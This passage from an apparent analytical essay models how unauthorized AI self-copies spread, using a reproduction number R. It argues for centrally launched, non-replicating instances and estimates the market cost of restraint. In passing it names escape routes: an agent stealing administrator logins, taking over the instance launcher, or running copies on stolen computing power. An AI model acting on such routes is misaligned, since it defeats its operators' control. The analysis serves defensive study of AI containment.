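In Tierra and Avida, programs were protected from being overwritten, but the simulator still deleted old ones to make room for new ones. An operator who wants to protect existing systems therefore also has to prevent new copies from replacing them, for example by never stopping an authorized process to make room for an unauthorized one.

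The protection in these simulations had no known flaws for programs to find, so the results provide little evidence about how long protection would last against a capable attacker.

#### Combining the measures

These measures reinforce each other because R is roughly a product. Suppose each unauthorized copy tries 20 machines. It gains access to 10% of them, half of those have enough unused computing power, and half of the resulting copies run long enough to try again. R is then 20 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. If computing power stopped being an obstacle, R would double to 1.

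This calculation assumes the obstacles are independent. They may not be, since an agent that steals an administrator's login details could get past all of them at once.

### High output without self-replicators

Some people might accept self-copying because they think it is the only way to get very high output. Nanotechnology had a similar debate, in which early fears centered on "grey goo", runaway machines that copy themselves from whatever material they find. According to Drexler's *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004), the message of *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (Phoenix and Drexler, 2004) is that molecular manufacturing is simpler and more efficient with systems that don't replicate themselves.

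Fast growth doesn't require self-replicators. Suppose a factory can build another in a day, but only when a central office sends it the plans and materials. Starting with one factory, if the office orders as many as it can, there are 1,024 after ten days, as many as with machines that double on their own. But if the office stops sending orders, growth stops. A machine that left the factory would have neither the plans nor the materials to make another.

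Companies can run AI systems in the same way. If a service needs 1,000 instances of a model, a separate program can start them and stop them when demand falls. The model doesn't need access to its weights or permission to rent computers. The company gets the capacity it wants without making the model a replicator.

The comparison is limited because the argument by Phoenix and Drexler concerns the design of physical machinery, and nobody has tested it on AI agents. A specialized machine can lack the parts it would need to copy itself. A general-purpose agent that can write code and manage servers already has most of the relevant skills, so its designers can withhold access but cannot easily remove those skills. The program that starts the instances also becomes an obvious target, since an agent that controlled it could copy itself with full authorization.

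### Would restrained systems lose market share?

Whether systems that copy themselves will outcompete those that don't commercially depends on what customers pay for. Customers generally pay for work, and self-copying gives them little benefit if a separate program can start new instances just as quickly. The Z80 programs that had to copy themselves solved fewer tasks, which is weak evidence that self-copying can be a burden.

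Restraint might still have disadvantages, such as delays while a person approves new instances. Even small disadvantages add up. Suppose two equally popular systems grow continuously at 5% and 3% per month, and the difference is due to the slower one's restraints. After 50 months, the slower system's share has fallen from 50% to 27%. It hasn't been displaced, because the market is growing and it has about 4.5 times as many users as at the start. If the total number of users were fixed, the same loss of share would mean losing almost half of its users.

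A rule that applied to every company could remove this disadvantage, and so could customers who refused to buy unrestrained systems. Real markets are slower and harder to control than the simulated market for arithmetic answers, but the payment rule matters in them too.

A copy running on stolen computing power does not need customers, so its spread depends on R rather than market share. But market share still affects how often such copies appear. If unrestrained systems have 73% of the market instead of 50%, and each is equally likely to start an unauthorized copy, they would start almost 50% more of them. With R below 1, the number of unauthorized copies running at any time would rise by the same proportion.
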